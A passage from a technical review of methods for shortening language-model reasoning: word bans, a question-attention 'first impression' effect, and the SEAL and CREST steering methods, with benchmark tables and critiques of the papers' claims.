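| QwQ-32B, AMC 2023 | 91.3% → 95.5% | 7,542 → 5,267 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 71.3% | 14,142 → 11,907 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 81.3% → 83.3% | 12,720 → 10,732 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 64.4% | 14,987 → 12,930 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B, MMMU-Pro (images) | 61.3% → 58.7% | 2,975 → 1,457 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B, EMMA-mini (images) | 34.8% → 27.5% | 5,734 → 2,269 |

On the mathematics benchmarks, replies were 13 to 31% shorter and accuracy changed by −2 to +6 points, a range close to noise on tests of 30 or 40 problems. On the image benchmarks, accuracy fell for both models on all four tests, by up to 7 points. The abstract's statement that the method does not compromise usefulness overstates the results on these tasks.

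The effect of a ban on accuracy also depends on the size of the model. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned a broader list of words, including ordinary ones such as "we" and "let". Qwen-7B gained about 2 points on AIME 2024 and lost about 2 on GSM8K, while Qwen-1.5B lost 5 and 3 points respectively. Their limit of 4,096 tokens favours methods that shorten replies. Without a ban, Qwen-7B solved only 21.6% of the AIME problems under this limit, compared with 51.7% in Liang and colleagues' tests. Banning random words gave lower accuracy than banning the reflection words in every comparison, so the results depend on which words are banned.

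Banning words such as "wait" removes the words more reliably than it stops the model from checking its work. Yu and colleagues found that models went on checking without the usual words. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found that penalising "wait" and "alternatively" increased the number of checks worded in other ways. A ban also applies to useful checks as well as redundant ones. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses of "wait" that come before the probability of the answer jumps, when the model is still revising its approach, from later uses. Only the later uses are obvious candidates for removal, because by then the model is mostly rechecking.

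### Attention to the question

Attention to the question may also prolong reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that a model forms a rough guess, which they call internal bias, as soon as it has processed the question. If its reasoning then leads to a different answer, it keeps checking.

Dang and colleagues estimated the model's initial guess by closing the think block immediately and collecting 64 direct answers to each question. They then measured how far these were from the answer the model gave after reasoning. On three tasks (counting letters, logic puzzles and AIME 2024), DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen-14B wrote 21 to 43% more tokens on the half of the questions with the largest differences than on the other half. Hard questions would produce the same pattern, since the initial guess is more often wrong on them. But Dang and colleagues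 point out that the models took about equally long to reach a first answer in their reasoning in both halves, and that the extra tokens came afterwards.

They then removed the question from the prompt as soon as Qwen-14B had produced its first answer, and let it continue from its own reasoning:

| Task | Average length | Cut in tokens after the first answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters, English | 541 → 453 | 31% | 93.8% → 93.2% |
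| Counting letters, Chinese | 1,082 → 783 | 36% | 73.4% → 72.9% |
| Logic puzzles | 6,321 → 5,858 | 33% | 27.2% → 29.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 10,796 → 7,706 | 53% | 63.3% → 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 13,429 → 10,303 | 34% | 36.7% → 46.7% |

The cuts of 31 to 53% apply only to the part after the first answer. Whole replies became 7 to 29% shorter. The AIME gains are one and three more problems solved, and Dang and colleagues attribute the improvements mainly to replies that had previously got stuck in repetition.

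The experiment shows that access to the question keeps the model reasoning, but it doesn't show that the first guess is the reason. Removing the question makes any kind of checking harder, because the model can no longer check whether it misread something. To test the guess more directly, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on right or wrong answers to particular letter-counting questions, then asked it those questions. Training on wrong answers lengthened the reasoning to 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on unrelated wrong statements. Training on right answers shortened it to 412 tokens, compared with 601 after training on unrelated right statements. This is good evidence that a prior answer affects reasoning length, at least on a simple task where the researchers trained the model on that answer.

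The attention measurements also fit the proposed mechanism. On the letter-counting task, attention to the question was more than four times as high at reflection steps as elsewhere. Dang and colleagues divided each attention weight by its value under uniform attention to correct for text length, and excluded the first three tokens because they act as attention sinks. But this correlation doesn't show that attention to the question causes reflection, since a model that has begun to check its work would naturally attend to the question, whatever prompted the check. Removing the question also changes the text, so blocking attention to the question only at the ends of steps would test the mechanism more precisely.

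The question effect resembles the termination circuit. In both accounts, the model continues when a stated answer disagrees with something it has already computed. The two studies used different models and methods, so they may have found different mechanisms. The question effect is still the clearest case in which earlier text prolongs reasoning, apparently through attention, without any special token.

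### Steering at the blank lines between steps

Reasoning models usually separate their steps with a blank line. What a model computes there determines the first word of the next step, such as "So" or "Wait", which makes the blank line a natural place to intervene. Chen and colleagues' method, SEAL, works like this:

1. The model solves 1,000 training problems, and the software splits the reasoning at the blank lines.
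2. Keywords sort the steps into execution (working through the solution), reflection (checking) and transition (trying another approach).
3. The researchers average the activity at the blank lines in one layer for execution steps, *H*<sub>E</sub>, and for the other two types together, *H*<sub>RT</sub>. The steering vector is **S** = *H*<sub>E</sub> − *H*<sub>RT</sub>.
4. When the model solves a new problem, the software adds the vector at every blank line: **h**′ = **h** + α**S**, with α = 1.

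The vector comes from layer 20 of Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-7B. In those layers, execution steps are clearly separate from reflection and transition steps, which look much alike. The table compares SEAL's results on MATH-500 with those of a penalty on the logits of reflection and transition words. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.

| Model and decoding | Unchanged | Word penalty | SEAL |
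|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, greedy | 67.0%, 4,526 | 76.6%, 3,340 | 78.0%, 3,154 |
| Qwen-1.5B, sampling | 79.9%, 4,021 | 80.3%, 3,218 | 81.6%, 2,976 |
| Qwen-7B, greedy | 85.8%, 3,389 | 87.4%, 2,807 | 89.4%, 2,661 |
| Qwen-7B, sampling | 89.7%, 3,334 | 90.3%, 2,831 | 91.3%, 2,695 |
| QwQ-32B, sampling | 91.1%, 3,650 | 92.1%, 3,150 | 92.5%, 3,160 |

The accuracy gain of up to 11 points highlighted in the abstract is for Qwen-1.5B with greedy decoding. With sampling, the usual way to run these models, the gain was 1.7 points. Sampling alone raised the model's score to 79.9%, above what SEAL achieved with greedy decoding. Small models easily fall into loops when they always take the most likely token, and much of the 11-point gain probably came from breaking those loops. The token savings were more robust, at 13 to 26% with sampling, but the simple word penalty achieved most of them.

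The direction of steering matters, since steering Qwen-7B away from execution steps lowered its greedy accuracy from 85.8% to 65.0%. The vector came from mathematics problems but also worked on programming tasks. However, it did not remove the effect of the first guess. When Dang and colleagues applied SEAL to letter counting, replies became shorter overall, but questions with a misleading first guess still took 39% longer than the others, compared with 32% without SEAL.

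Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, intervened on individual attention heads at the same blank lines. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the head's output whether a step was straightforward or involved checking, backtracking or similar behaviour. For some heads, the classifier was more than 85% accurate. Classifiers did little better than chance at randomly chosen tokens, so this information is concentrated at the blank lines.

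In a pilot test on Qwen-1.5B, weakening or strengthening the checking pattern in the 7% of attention heads whose classifiers performed best changed the number of reasoning steps. Doing the same in the 7% whose classifiers performed worst had almost no effect. In one example, the model solved a problem correctly in 17 steps normally, 12 with the pattern weakened and 45 with it strengthened.

The full method, CREST, needs no steering strength. For each chosen head, with output **x** and a checking direction **v** of length 1, it removes the part of **x** along **v** and restores the original length:

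**x**′ = (‖**x**‖ / ‖**u**‖) · **u**, where **u** = **x** − (**x** · **v**)**v**.

If **x** = (3, 4) and **v** = (1, 0), then **u** = (0, 4), and rescaling gives (0, 5). The results were:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.0% → 84.8% | 5,497 → 4,106 |
| Qwen-1.5B, AMC 2023 | 72.5% → 90.0% | 8,951 → 5,584 |
| Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 91.6% → 92.4% | 4,020 → 2,661 |
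| 32B distillation, AIME 2022–2025 | 62.2% → 63.0% | 11,823 → 9,903 |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2022–2025 | 77.5% → 77.5% | 15,456 → 14,135 |
| Qwen3-30B, LiveCodeBench | 66.5% → 73.1% | 15,307 → 15,317 |

The 17.5-point gain on AMC 2023 is seven problems out of 40, and accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed. Token use fell by about a third for Qwen-7B but by less than 10% for Qwen3-30B, whose outputs on programming tasks were no shorter. In the same tests, SEAL, which shares an author with CREST, shortened reasoning on MATH-500 but slightly lowered accuracy for both small models.

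CREST is also less selective than the pilot suggests. Zhang and colleagues got the best results by steering 38% of all heads, and they chose this share using AIME problems that also appear in the evaluation. Results from steering so many heads are not evidence that a small group controls reasoning length.

### Consequences for control through tags

SEAL and CREST act at a structural token, but neither changes how much any token attends to it. SEAL adds a vector to the residual stream, and CREST edits the outputs of attention heads. Their success is evidence that the ends of reasoning steps are good places to influence length, but it provides little evidence about whether attention to a blank line or a think tag has the same influence.

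Controlling reasoning length only through attention to tags would have a limited effect. In Think mode, the opening think tag is the only tag in the text while the model reasons. Changing the model's attention to it might make the model more or less likely to check its work, but the question, the model's own uses of "wait" and the lack of a stated answer could still keep it reasoning.

Attention to other parts of the text looks more promising for controlling reasoning length. Attention heads must carry earlier results to the point where the model states an answer, and attention to the question seems to encourage further checking. Changing those connections would affect whether the model continues or stops more directly than changing attention to a tag thousands of tokens earlier.

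The closing tag can receive attention only after software has inserted it, and by then a separate rule has already determined where to stop.
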